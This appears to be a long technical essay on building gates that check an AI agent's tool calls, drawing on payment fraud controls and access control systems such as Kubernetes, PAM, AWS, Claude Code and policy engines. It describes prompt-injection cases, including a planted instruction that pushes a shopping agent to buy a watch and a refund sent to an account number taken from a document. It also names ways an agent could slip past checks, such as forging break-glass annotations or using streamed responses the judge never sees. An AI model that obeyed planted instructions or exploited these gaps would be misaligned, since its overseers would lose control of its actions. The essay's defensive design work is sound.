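The regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over 90 days. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. The rate includes payments that went through strong authentication, so it covers the provider's whole remote business, not just the exempted part. Consult Hyperion (2017), a payments consultancy, pointed out that a provider could have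 many small frauds and still qualify, because the rate depends on value. For example, a thousand frauds of €5 count the same as ten of €500.

Suppose a provider processes €100 million in card payments over 90 days, of which €50,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt payments of up to €250. If the rate rises to 0.08%, the article on *Cessation of exemptions based on transaction risk analysis* requires the provider to report this to the authorities immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. According to Consult Hyperion, a provider loses the exemption after two consecutive quarters above the limit. This provider would then drop to the €100 ceiling, where 0.08% is still acceptable.

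A payment usually involves two providers, one for the customer and one for the shop. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, has confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate.

*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the EU Council adopted its position on the Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. According to Zammit and Savona, the agreed text keeps strong authentication, clarifies the risk-analysis exemption and requires the EBA to update the technical standards. Those standards set the permitted fraud rates, so the rates could change. PwC Legal (2026) expects most of the new standards 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force. The news agency Radiocor reports that the regulation's measures will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, and the law firm Dudkowiak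 considers 2028 realistic. Until then, the current rates remain in use.

A company could set an agent's refund limit in the same way, raising it when measured losses are low and automatically lowering it when they rise. Unlike the AWS trust score, this limit would depend only on losses. But the method needs a large volume of payments. If a shop refunds $1 million in a quarter, a single improper refund of $180 gives a loss rate of 0.018%, which exceeds the 0.01% threshold. At that volume, the rate would depend heavily on chance, and a shop with fewer refunds would learn even less from it.

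### Stripe Radar: allow rules come before block rules

Shops that use the payment company Stripe can write their own fraud rules in a system called Radar. Stripe's *Rules reference* gives the order in which Radar evaluates them:

1. Rules that request 3D Secure, in which the issuer authenticates the customer during an online purchase.
2. Rules that allow a payment.
3. Rules that block a payment.
4. Rules that send a payment for review.

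Radar stops evaluating rules when a payment matches an allow, block or review rule, but continues after requesting 3D Secure. Allow rules therefore override block rules, the opposite of the order "deny > approve > allow" that Raghav and colleagues use for agents.

Stripe's example has five rules. Two of them allow payments below $10 and payments made within the US at normal risk. Two others block high-risk payments and payments above $1,000, and the last sends payments with foreign cards for review. The order changes several results:

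| Payment | Radar's order | Denial first |
|---|---|---|
| $8, high risk | Runs | Blocked |
| $1,500 within the US, normal risk | Runs | Blocked |
| $1,500, high risk | Blocked | Blocked |
| $200 from abroad with a foreign card, normal risk | Runs, then goes to review | Waits for approval |

Radar's rule order makes it easy for a shop to write exceptions for trusted customers, but it also makes broad allow rules dangerous. If a refund gate used this order, a rule that allowed refunds of up to $200 would let request C through before the gate reached the rule against refunds to destinations taken from documents.

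Reviews also work differently. Stripe charges the customer first and queues the order for someone to review later. The shop can still refund the payment or stop the delivery, so a delayed review is often good enough. Rapyd, another payment company, also puts allow rules first, but someone must approve or decline a payment under review within seven days.

Radar can fail open when data is missing. Any comparison with a missing value counts as false, so a rule that blocks a certain email domain does nothing if the shop never collected the email address. Putting "not" in front of the comparison still gives false, so the shop has to test explicitly for a missing value. In a refund gate that worked this way, a rule that blocked destinations labelled "document" would miss request C if the label were lost, but a rule that permitted only destinations from approved sources would still stop it.

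As in the Agent Control Protocol, Radar's counters exclude the payment it is evaluating. Rules that need information from the issuer run after the others. This order doesn't change whether Radar blocks a payment, but it can change which rule the decision is attributed to.

### False declines

In payments, a false denial is usually called a false decline. It happens when a shop or bank refuses a payment that the real cardholder wanted to make. Reliable public measurements of how often this happens are scarce, partly because the cardholder can't dispute a charge that never occurred and the bank may never learn whether the attempt was fraudulent. The raw decline rate is not a substitute, because it also counts payments refused for lack of funds and fraud that the bank stopped correctly.

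Companies can estimate the effect of a new rule by running it on past payments. Stripe offers such a test, which groups the payments that the rule would have blocked. One group contains successful payments that nobody has refunded or yet identified as fraudulent. If a rule would have blocked 200 past payments, and 180 of them fall into this group, up to 180 might have been false declines. The true number could be lower because some cardholders report fraud weeks later.

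A shop learns much less from the test about rules already in force, because the payments those rules blocked never went through. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that its fraud models learn from payments that businesses mark as fraudulent. A model that has wrongly blocked a group of customers gets no such information about them. To measure the error directly, a company would have to let through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise block, and accept some fraud.

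### Signed mandates for purchases by agents

All these systems assume that a person has chosen to buy something. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google launched in 2025, addresses the questions that arise when an agent does the buying, including whether the user authorised this particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if it doesn't. The protocol produces signed evidence and leaves cards, banks or other payment systems to move the money.

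AP2's current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of signed record. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, with limits the user approved in advance, or closed, with the details of one purchase.

Suppose a user wants running shoes for no more than $120 from a particular shop and will be asleep when they go on sale. The purchase works as follows:

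1. The agent drafts open mandates with these limits. A trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows them to the user, who approves them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates, which contain the hash of the shop's record.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
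5. The shop checks the checkout mandate, confirms that the hash matches its own record, and tests the basket against each limit.
6. The payment processor checks that the credential covers this basket. The parties receive signed receipts.

If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it directly, so the open mandates are unnecessary. Whether or not the user is present, AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for every verification, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to communicate. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

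If a planted instruction persuades the agent to buy a $400 watch, the purchase fails the mandate checks because the price exceeds the $120 limit. A $119 pair in the wrong size passes every check unless the mandate specifies a size. The agent also drafts the mandates, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. The user therefore has to read the trusted screen carefully, a weakness shared by other approval prompts.

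An agent could also use an open mandate to pay for more than one purchase. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A compromised agent might ignore this rule, so a careful credential provider would keep its own record of which mandates have already led to a payment.

### Visa and Mastercard: recognising the agent

The card networks have concentrated on helping shops recognise legitimate agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a signature that the agent attaches to its web request and the shop verifies. VentureBeat reports that the shop, or a company that runs its web infrastructure, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The request can also indicate whether the agent is browsing or buying, whether the customer already has an account, and how the customer will pay.

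Mastercard's Agent Pay also bases its signatures on a proposal called Web Bot Auth. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, whose authors worked with both networks, this makes each request verifiable, time-limited and impossible to replay. Mastercard tells shops to check the agent's signature, the token that identifies the customer, the signature on the payment data, the nonce, and the hash of the payment credential.

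| | AP2 | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Mandates with the user's limits | The agent's signature on a web request | The agent's signature, a customer token and signed payment data |
| Who checks it | Credential provider, shop and payment processor | Shop or its infrastructure provider | Shop |
| What a successful check establishes | The purchase fits the limits that the user approved | An agent approved by Visa sent this request, and nobody altered it | A recognised agent sent the request, with valid customer and payment data |

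A shop may need more than one of these. The agent's signature alone doesn't show that the user wanted this purchase. A mandate addresses this, but the shop may want to identify the agent earlier, while it is only browsing.

The published adoption figures count the companies that support a protocol, not the purchases made with it. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 companies supported AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* lists 12 launch partners for Visa's protocol in October 2025, among them Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe. AP2 is still changing. It started with three kinds of mandate, for intent, basket and payment, and version 0.2 appeared in April 2026, according to Eco.

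### Where the comparison with payments breaks down

Designers of agent gates can borrow several good practices from payment systems, including recording every problem, letting later stages make a decision stricter but never looser, and tying each result to its request. But two features of payments make checks easier to design, and their errors easier to tolerate, than they are for agent actions.

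The first is that a card purchase has few fields. The amount is a number, the currency comes from a list, and every shop sends much the same message. EMV can therefore describe the important problems in 40 bits and use the same bits in terminals around the world. An agent may have dozens of tools with different arguments, some of which accept free text or code. Similar checks would work for Request A, which resembles a card payment, but not for an email that promises a customer a discount, because no fixed field shows whether the shop can keep the promise.

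Card errors are also often reversible. If a cardholder disputes a payment, the issuer can charge it back, which takes the money from the shop's bank and, usually, from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence. The card networks' rules determine who bears the loss, and good authentication can shift it to another party. For example, VoucherCart, which sells gift voucher software, says that liability for a payment disputed as fraudulent should move from the shop to the issuer if the customer passed 3D Secure.

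A bank can therefore approve a slightly suspicious payment, because the payment can be reversed and the rules specify who pays. A chargeback cannot undo the leak of a document or the deletion of a file that has no backup. Some mistaken payments cannot be reversed this way either. The refund in request C would go to a bank account, which a thief could empty before the shop noticed, and there would be no cardholder's bank to reverse the payment.

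Banks also learn from chargebacks which approvals were mistakes, whereas an agent's mistakes may go unreported for months, or nobody may connect them with the agent. AP2's mandates and receipts can help establish what happened in a disputed purchase, but others must settle the dispute. There may be no agreed procedure for a deleted database or a misleading email, and the company, its software supplier and the harmed customer may blame one another.

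A company can delay some agent actions or make them reversible. For example, it can keep deleted files in a recovery folder for 30 days, delay outgoing emails by ten minutes, or hold refunds to new accounts overnight. A review after the agent acts can then still prevent the damage, just as a shop can stop a delivery after Stripe has charged the card. If nobody can delay or undo an action, the company has to review it before the agent acts.

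## Staged checks in access control and in agent gateways

Access control systems for servers can rarely rely on undoing a mistake, so they make the whole decision before an action runs. Kubernetes, Linux logins and Amazon's cloud all use several checks, but they combine the results differently. Companies that build agent products have adopted many of the same rules.

### Kubernetes: changes first, validation last

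Every change to a Kubernetes cluster, the group of machines it manages, goes through the API server. In its guide to API access, Kubernetes sets out the checks in this order:

| Step | What happens | How several checks combine |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The server establishes who sent the request, for example from a certificate or a token | One success is enough |
| Authorisation | The server compares the user, the action and the object with its policies | One permission is enough |
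| Mutating admission | Software may change the request or reject it | One rejection is final |
| Validating admission | Software may reject the request but not change it | One rejection is final |

An extra authorisation module therefore usually widens access, while an extra validating check can only narrow it. The two steps also use different information. Authorisation can establish that an agent may update a workload, but only admission can inspect the update's contents and detect that it scales the workload to zero. This is why Podala Narasimha's design bans such updates in the admission policy.

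Validation comes last because a change can break a rule that the original request obeyed. Suppose a company allows containers (packaged programs) only from its own software registry, and a mutating step adds a logging container from a public registry. If validation ran first, it would check only the approved container, and the server would store the public one unchecked. Kubernetes (2019) explains that when validation runs last, it checks the version that the server will store. For the same reason, a refund gate has to fill in a missing amount before it compares the amount with a limit.

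A mutating step can also reject requests, but Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* recommends a validating step for checking the final object, because another mutating step may change the object after the first has checked it.

Some changes to requests restore a check the system would otherwise skip. Once a machine has downloaded a private container image, any user whose program runs on that machine can use the image if they know its name. An optional step, AlwaysPullImages, rewrites every request so that the machine needs valid credentials for the image each time. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the result of an earlier check applies here, because without this step the first user's permission would extend to every other user of that machine.

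An early Kubernetes design document puts the quota check last, so that a request rejected by an earlier step doesn't use up any quota. If a step that updates a counter runs earlier, its developers need a way to correct the count because, as the Kubernetes project points out, a later check may still reject the request.

Kubernetes does not run admission checks on reads, so no admission rule can stop an agent that has permission to read a cluster's stored passwords. It covers part of intake, by filling in defaults, and part of origin verification, since it identifies the sender of a request but not the text that led to it. It has no general risk score and no built-in way to hold a request for a person to review. By default, it refuses any request that no policy permits.

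### PAM: how swapping two lines changes who gets in

Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM) let a Linux administrator assemble a login procedure from separate checks. A configuration file lists the modules in order and gives each a flag. Linux-PAM's *pam.conf(5)* defines the four basic flags:

| Flag | If the module succeeds | If the module fails |
|---|---|---|
| `required` | PAM continues | PAM continues, but refuses the user at the end |
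| `requisite` | PAM continues | PAM refuses the user immediately |
| `sufficient` | PAM accepts the user immediately, unless an earlier required module has failed | PAM ignores the failure and continues |
| `optional` | The result counts only if no other module is in the stack | The same |

Red Hat once published a five-line stack for rlogin, an old program for logging in over a network. Three of its lines are enough to show the effect of order:

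```
auth required   pam_nologin.so
auth sufficient pam_rhosts_auth.so
auth required   pam_stack.so service=system-auth
```

The top line refuses ordinary users while the system is closed for maintenance. The middle line accepts users without a password if they connect from a trusted computer. The bottom line runs the system's normal password check.

| Ordinary user | Original order | Top and middle lines swapped | Middle and bottom lines swapped |
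|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted computer, no password | Gets in | Gets in | Refused |
| Trusted computer, no password, during maintenance | Refused | Gets in | Refused |
| Other computer, correct password | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Other computer, correct password, during maintenance | Refused | Refused | Refused |

If the trusted-computer check is moved to the top, PAM stops as soon as that check succeeds and skips the maintenance check. Moving it to the bottom makes it useless, because PAM has already required a password from every user by then. Neither change alters a module or a flag, and an administrator who tests only by logging in with a password from an ordinary computer will notice no difference.

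Red Hat notes that the order of `required` modules is not critical, and that order matters only because of the `sufficient` and `requisite` flags. A `sufficient` module is risky because an early acceptance skips any later check that would have refused the request. Stripe Radar's allow rules carry the same risk. A failed `requisite` module causes an immediate refusal, which can't let anyone in and can stop a user from typing a password over an unsafe connection, but may also help an attacker work out which accounts exist. Linux-PAM leaves administrators to weigh these risks.

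PAM covers the identity part of origin verification. A separate group of its modules handles simple authorisation, such as restricting logins by time of day. PAM has no risk score. A badly formatted configuration line generally makes authentication fail, so typing errors often lock people out.

### AWS: limits that grant nothing

Amazon's cloud, AWS, denies every request by default, and an explicit denial in any applicable policy is final. To succeed, a request needs a grant, which typically comes from a policy attached to the user or program that makes it. A company can also set organisation-wide limits, known as service control policies, and a permissions boundary for an individual user or role. These limits restrict grants but never add to them. For a program whose only grants come from its own policies, the basic rule is

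effective permissions = (grants ∩ organisation's limit ∩ boundary) − explicit denials.

Suppose an agent's policy lets it read, write and delete files. The organisation's limit covers reading, writing and sharing, and the boundary covers all four actions. A separate policy forbids writing to the payroll folder. The agent can read any file and write to any folder except payroll. It can't delete files, because the organisation's limit omits deletion, or share them, because no policy grants sharing.

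As in a delegation chain, a team can write its own grants but can't exceed the limits the company sets through service control policies. Those policies don't apply to the organisation's management account, so they don't restrict an agent that runs there. A file store can also have its own policy, and within a single account that policy can give an agent access even if the agent's own policies don't grant it. An administrator who reviews only the agent's policies may therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

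AWS access control identifies the caller and authorises the action, but it does not score risk or track which document or message prompted the request.

### NIST and BeyondCorp: criteria, scores and trust tiers

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) describes systems that don't trust a request merely because it comes from inside a company's network. It distinguishes criteria-based decisions from score-based ones. A criteria-based system grants access only if the request meets a set of conditions, such as a valid login from an approved device. A score-based system weights several kinds of evidence, adds up the results, and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. A request with a lower total may get reduced access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

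The refund gate uses both methods. Its rule about where a destination came from is a criterion, and its points add up to a score, as in risk-adaptive access control.

NIST also distinguishes systems that judge each request alone from those that consider the requester's recent behaviour. An employee in human resources may open personnel files every day, so only a system that considers this history can detect when the employee opens an abnormal number of them.

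Google's BeyondCorp applies these ideas to the company's own staff. After attackers broke into Google's systems in 2009, the company stopped treating its office network as trusted. Employees reach internal applications through a proxy that verifies their login and device certificate. An access control engine then checks the employee's groups and the device's trust tier, which software calculates from facts such as whether the device has recent security updates. Each application has a minimum tier, which reduces the assessment of several facts to a simple criterion.

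Google's engineers reported in 2016 that poor equipment records could cause false denials, cutting off legitimate devices even when the policy was correct. For example, a mistyped identifier might prevent the software from matching two records of the same laptop. The engineers also built a recovery method with few dependencies, since a failure of the access system could otherwise lock out the people who had to repair it.

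BeyondCorp establishes which person and device are involved, but not what prompted an agent's request.

### Claude Code: rules before permission modes

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Its developer kit lets companies build other agents with the same permission system. When the model requests a tool, the software goes through these steps, as Anthropic documents:

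1. **Hooks.** The company's own code can deny the call, change it or pass it on.
2. **Deny rules.** A match blocks the call.
3. **Ask rules.** A match requires confirmation.
4. **Permission mode.** A general setting may approve the call.
5. **Allow rules.** A match approves the call.
6. **Approval callback.** The application decides, usually by asking the user.

If a hook returns "allow", Claude Code still applies the deny and ask rules, so code that can change a request runs before rules that can refuse it, as in Kubernetes. When hooks disagree, the order of priority is deny, defer, ask, then allow. Claude Code enforces all of this outside the model. Prompt instructions can influence what the model attempts, but Anthropic states that they don't change what Claude Code allows.

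A narrower rule does not override a broader one. If a company denies every command that begins with `aws`, a separate rule that allows one harmless `aws` command has no effect. To allow that command, the company has to narrow the ban. This makes exceptions awkward to write, but nobody can accidentally weaken a ban by adding a permission.

Docker's *Permissions* gives a different order for the company's own agent software, which checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose a programmer allows all commands for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, but wants a prompt before the agent publishes anything with it. Claude Code would ask before publishing, but Docker's software would apply the broad permission first and publish without asking. Both systems check deny rules first, so a company that copied its rules from Claude Code to Docker's software would keep its bans but could lose prompts.

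The permission mode determines what happens to many of the calls that the rules don't settle. One mode approves file edits, while `bypassPermissions` approves every call that reaches the mode check, so allow rules have no effect in that mode. Deny rules still block calls in every mode. In auto mode, the default since August 2026, Anthropic's classifier may decide calls that no rule covers, and that part of the process is not deterministic.

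Claude Code's authorisation stage is well developed and includes escalation. Its intake is weaker because many command rules match text, and differently worded commands can have the same effect. The rules don't track where an argument came from, and Claude Code has no numerical risk score. A company could add an origin check or a risk score in a hook.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: denial unless a rule permits the call

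Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for building and running agents. Its gateway presents a company's software to agents as MCP tools, and a policy layer checks the calls that pass through the gateway. Administrators can write the rules in the Cedar policy language, or describe them in plain English and have the service draft them in Cedar.

A rule can refer to the caller's identity, the tool and the arguments. For example, the shop could permit members of its support team to issue refunds of less than $500. The gateway denies a call if no rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it. These defaults apply only after an administrator has attached policies to the gateway and turned on enforcement. In log-only mode, the policy layer records whether it would have allowed each call but doesn't block any, so a company can find false denials before they affect anyone.

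Under the sample rule, all four refund requests would run. The policy layer has structured requests, a verified caller and authorisation, but no built-in provenance labels or risk score. Its rules return only allow or deny, so a shop that wanted staff to review request B would need other software to hold the refund.

### Okta's Agent Gateway: identity at the moment of the call

Okta sells login and identity services to companies. Its Agent Gateway gives agents a single MCP address for reaching their tools. According to Okta (2026), for each call the gateway validates the agent and the user behind it, checks the policies for that agent, and obtains a short-lived credential for the tool. It also records both identities and the outcome. A related product secures handovers between agents and puts the chain of delegation into a token.

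The agent never holds the tool's credential, so a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it. However, if the policy allows refunds, the identity checks would still pass request C.

Okta previously decided who could log in, and other software carried the traffic that followed. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Ric Smith, Okta's president of products and technology, described the move into carrying that traffic as "a very different transition" for the company. In 2027 Okta plans to add intent-based authorisation, which would take account of the agent's context and the tools it may use. Zhu and Wang's intent certificates have a similar purpose. According to Anthony, how narrowly to set such permissions without blocking legitimate work remains an open research question.

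Okta leaves rate limiting to the customer's existing gateway, according to its *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise*, and describes no risk score. A company that wants to combine frequency with identity, as the Agent Control Protocol does, would have to connect that gateway to Okta's. Okta does not specify in its announcement or product description what happens to a call that no policy covers. Buyers need to test this, and must apply for access because Okta offers the gateway as a research release.

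| | Claude Code | AgentCore policy layer | Okta Agent Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Tool name and input; hooks can change them | Structured MCP calls | MCP calls |
| Sender and authority | The user's session and settings | The caller's verified identity | The agent and the user behind it |
| Source of each argument | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not described |
| Risk score | None, though a classifier reviews calls in auto mode | None built in | None described |
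| Authorisation | Deny, ask or allow | Deny or allow | Policies on the tools each agent may use |
| Call that no rule covers | Depends on the permission mode | Denied, once enforcement is on | Not specified |

All three products would need an additional check to stop request C for the reason the refund gate stops it.

### Misconfigured checks

Older versions of the Kubernetes API server could listen on two ports. One used encryption and applied authentication, authorisation and admission checks. The other was meant for testing and for components on the same machine, and it applied only admission checks. Since reads skip admission, anyone who reached this port could read the cluster's data without passing any check.

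The port was normally accessible only from the machine itself, but an operator could open it to other machines by changing its address in a single setting. An agent able to run commands on that machine could have used the port without that change. The checks behind the encrypted port did not apply to requests sent this way, which is the kind of bypass that Anderson's reference monitor has to exclude. Kubernetes has since removed the port.

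Copying a sample configuration can also make a check fail open. Kubernetes has an optional check that queries an outside service to decide whether to accept a container image. The example in the Kubernetes documentation sets `defaultAllow: true`, which accepts the image if the service fails. An administrator who copies the example may not discover this until the service goes down.

The name of a setting can be misleading. In Claude Code, the configuration value `default` selects the mode that reviews every action, but users now get auto mode by default. *Stop asking me* (2026), a guide to Claude Code's permissions, describes a related problem with `dontAsk`, a stricter mode that refuses calls unless a rule has approved them. If a programmer sets `dontAsk` in personal settings and the shared project file sets `default`, the project's value takes precedence in a terminal session. Calls that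 the programmer expected the software to refuse will then produce prompts, which a tired user may approve.

### Exceptions that accumulate

In Claude Code, a single setting such as a project's mode can replace a personal one, but *Stop asking me* notes that permission lists from different files merge. If a programmer allowed a broad group of commands for all projects last year, and a colleague now writes a short, careful list for a sensitive project, the old permission still applies alongside the new list. To withdraw it, somebody has to delete it or add a deny rule.

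This would matter less if people regularly removed permissions they no longer needed. Okta says they rarely do so when a project ends or an agent's role changes. Okta benefits from this claim because it sells a product that reviews such permissions, but the merging of lists shows how an unused permission can survive even when a team believes it has set a strict policy. An expiry date on each exception, like the time limit on AGATE's approvals, would end the permission without anyone having to remember to remove it.

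Emergency exceptions can become a general way to bypass the rules. Kubernetes can have an outside service approve or reject container images, and can send it annotations that the requester attached to the pod, including a request to "break glass" and override the policy. Kubernetes does not validate these annotations. If the service accepted the request without checking it, an agent that writes its own pod descriptions could grant itself the exception. To prevent this, the service would have to look up the emergency ticket in a system that the agent can't edit, and confirm that the ticket covers this image and is still open.

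### Stages added later in the wrong place

Suppose the shop builds its refund agent with Anthropic's developer kit and adds the refund tool to the allow rules so that staff don't have to confirm every payment. After a fraud, a programmer adds a check to the approval callback on where each destination came from. The check works in isolation but never runs on a refund, because an allow rule has already approved the call. Anthropic warns about this and recommends a hook for any check that must apply to every call. The same code in a hook would run before the allow rules and could deny request C.

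PAM has a less visible version of the problem. A rule can make PAM skip a fixed number of the modules that follow it. Suppose a rule skips the next two modules when it succeeds, and an administrator later inserts a new check directly below it. For users who trigger the skip, PAM now passes over the new check and the first old module but runs the second, which may refuse them. The administrator has to recount every skip that passes over the new check.

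Kubernetes avoids some of these mistakes by giving each kind of step a fixed phase. A company that adds a validating check doesn't have to choose where it runs, because the server runs it after all changes to the request. But somebody can still put a check in the wrong phase. If a company writes its rule about approved software registries as a mutating step, a later step can add a container that breaks the rule. Testing each check alone will miss this, but sending a forbidden request through the complete sequence, with all the usual permissions and defaults in force, can reveal it.

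## Fixed stages compared with policy engines and language-model judges

Instead of writing its own fixed stages to decide whether a tool call runs, a company can use a policy engine, a general-purpose program that evaluates rules written in a policy language. It can also use an LLM judge, a second language model that assesses whether the gate should allow the proposed action. Taking tools and permissions away from the agent reduces the number of calls that need a decision.

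### Fixed stages and the price of simple rules

In a gate with fixed stages, programmers write the checks as ordinary code. Most rules are comparisons, such as whether the amount is below $500 or the currency is on a list. The program can be short enough for one person to read in full, which helps it meet Anderson's requirement that engineers can analyse and test a reference monitor completely. An auditor can rerun an old decision and get the same answer. Uchibeke's policy packs for agents and the shop's table of risk points both work this way.

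However, simple comparisons cannot express many real policies. Chernov (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in *Brain API* on 49 production policies from Gatekeeper, a library of rules for Kubernetes. Rules that compare one field with one value covered only 3 of the 49. Real policies often apply to whole lists, such as a requirement that every container's image come from an allowed repository. Adding rules that check each item in a list raised coverage to 28. The rules still could not express policies that needed totals or general regular expressions (patterns for matching text).

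Refund rules vary in the same way. "No more than $500" requires a single comparison, "every returned item has reached the warehouse" requires a check on each item, and "no more than $1,000 per customer per month" requires a total. Code can calculate the total beforehand and store it in a field, which reduces the last rule to a single comparison. That code then matters as much as the rule, but someone who reads only the rules will not see it.

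Chernov's prototype matched Gatekeeper's published verdict in all 42 test cases that Chernov could encode. But a set of example policies for the Cedar language exposed three defects, one of which was that the prototype allowed anything no rule mentioned. This default suits Gatekeeper's rules, which list what to reject, but access policies usually list what to permit, and the prototype would have inverted every one of them.

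### XACML: one pair of rules, two outcomes

With a policy engine, a company can change its rules without releasing new code. If several teams write rules, the engine also needs a way to combine their results. XACML, a policy language that dates from 2003, requires the author of each policy to choose a method, called a combining algorithm. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a draft of the next version, a single denial determines the result under deny-overrides, while under first-applicable the result comes from the first rule in the list that applies to the request.

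Suppose the shop has these two rules, in this order:

1. Permit refunds of up to $500 on a logged-in customer's own order.
2. Deny refunds whose destination comes from a document.

| Request | First-applicable | First-applicable, rules swapped | Deny-overrides, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $180 to the card on file | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| C: $180 to an account number from a document | Permit | Deny | Deny |
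| $600 to the card on file | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Request C matches both rules, so its result depends on the combining algorithm and, under first-applicable, on the order of the rules. First-applicable lets an author put an exception above a ban, which has the same benefits and dangers as Stripe Radar's allow rules. Under deny-overrides, as in Claude Code, a request that matches a ban is denied even if it also matches an exception.

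No rule covers the $600 refund, so the engine returns "not applicable" instead of a denial. XACML also has an "indeterminate" result for cases the engine cannot evaluate. A gate that fails closed has to refuse the request in both cases.

An XACML policy can contain other policies, each with its own combining algorithm, and this can hide a denial. Suppose the fraud team puts its ban inside a policy that uses permit-overrides, where one permit overrides any denial. If another rule in that policy permits the refund, the inner policy returns a permit, so the company's outer policy cannot act on the denial even if it uses deny-overrides.

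XACML has no separate result for escalation. The engine can instead return a permit with an obligation, which is an instruction the enforcement point must carry out, such as getting a staff member's approval first.

### Cedar and Rego

Cedar, which AWS developed, has one fixed combining method. A request needs at least one matching `permit` rule and no matching `forbid` rule. The shop's two rules might look like this:

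```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.destination_source == "document" };
```

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, and its authors write the combining method themselves:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.amount <= 500
    not denied
}

denied if input.destination_source == "document"
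```

Both versions refuse request C, but in Rego the refusal depends on the line `not denied`. If a colleague adds a second `allow` rule without that line, Open Policy Agent treats the two rules as alternatives, and the new one may allow request C. In Cedar, a new `permit` rule cannot override the ban.

| | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Allow or deny | Any structured data, including "escalate" or a list of reason codes |
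| Conflicting rules | `forbid` wins | The author decides |
| Order of rules | No effect | No effect, except in `else` chains |
| Lists and totals | Tests whether a set contains given values; no loops or totals | Checks each item, counts and adds |
| Outside data | Only what the application supplies | Can also call a web service during evaluation |
| Formal analysis | Software can translate policies into logic and prove properties of them | No method covers the whole language |

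Rego can express far more, including the Gatekeeper policies that Chernov's simpler rules could not express. But a Rego policy that calls a web service during evaluation may not be deterministic unless the gate first loads the service's response into the recorded state, as Fatmi recommends.

Cedar's restrictions make formal analysis practical. Suppose the shop wants to rewrite its refund policy without permitting anything new. Analysis software can search every possible request for one that the new version permits and the old one denies. It either returns such a request, for example a refund of $501, or proves that none exists. Ordinary tests cover only the requests that somebody thought to include. However, a proof about the label "document" does not show that the gate labelled the account number correctly.

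Like Radar's block rules, both versions above fail open if the label on the destination is missing. Cedar skips a rule that causes an error, and in Rego the comparison has no result, so `denied` never becomes true. If the shop has described its data in a schema, Cedar's validator can warn about fields that may be missing. The fix in either language is again to permit only approved sources.

### Google's rules in plain English

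Neither language can directly enforce a rule against promising customers something the shop cannot deliver, because no field records what an email promises. An LLM judge can check for such promises by reading the email.

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a judge that applies rules written in plain English. A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts each tool call the model proposes and sends it to the judge, along with the conversation, the list of tools and the company's rules. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the policy engine replaces the call with a denial message, and the agent receives the reason.

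*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent. One rule allows unreleased quarterly results to be sent only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. It also blocks the deletion of draft forecasts, because the instruction to delete them came from hidden text in a document, not from the user.

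Checking the recipient's address needs only a comparison. Recognising unreleased results that an email paraphrases requires understanding the text, and a search for copied text, such as AGATE's, would probably miss them. For request C, a judge could also check whether the attached document is an ordinary bank statement or contains a planted instruction, which the refund gate ignores. This might spare an honest customer a refusal, but an attacker could then succeed by writing a convincing bank statement.

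The feature was in preview in November 2026. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary, recommends a trial run before enforcement, and presents the judge as an addition to ordinary access control. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so an agent that uses them avoids the check. It can only allow or deny a call, so a company that wants a person to review some calls has to arrange that separately.

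Some of Google's sample rules do not need a language-model judge. For example, a single comparison would exactly enforce the rule "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less".

### Microsoft Decision-1: a model gives probabilities and code applies thresholds

Microsoft's Decision-1 estimates probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text (Jaloza, *Microsoft-Decision-1*, 2026). Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) shows how to build a gate around it. In one example, a user asks for a refund on a $45 item and the agent proposes to pay $450.

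The gate sends the model the user's task, the material the agent has read and the proposed action, in three separate fields. It asks five questions in a single request:

1. Is the action within the scope of the task?
2. Is it destructive?
3. Does it come from an injected instruction?
4. Is the risk low, medium, high or critical?
5. Should the gate allow the action, ask a person or block it?

Ordinary code then compares the probabilities with thresholds and runs a fixed rule check. The company can change a threshold without retraining the model. If the gate records the probabilities, an auditor can replay the code's decision exactly, but may not be able to reproduce the model's answers.

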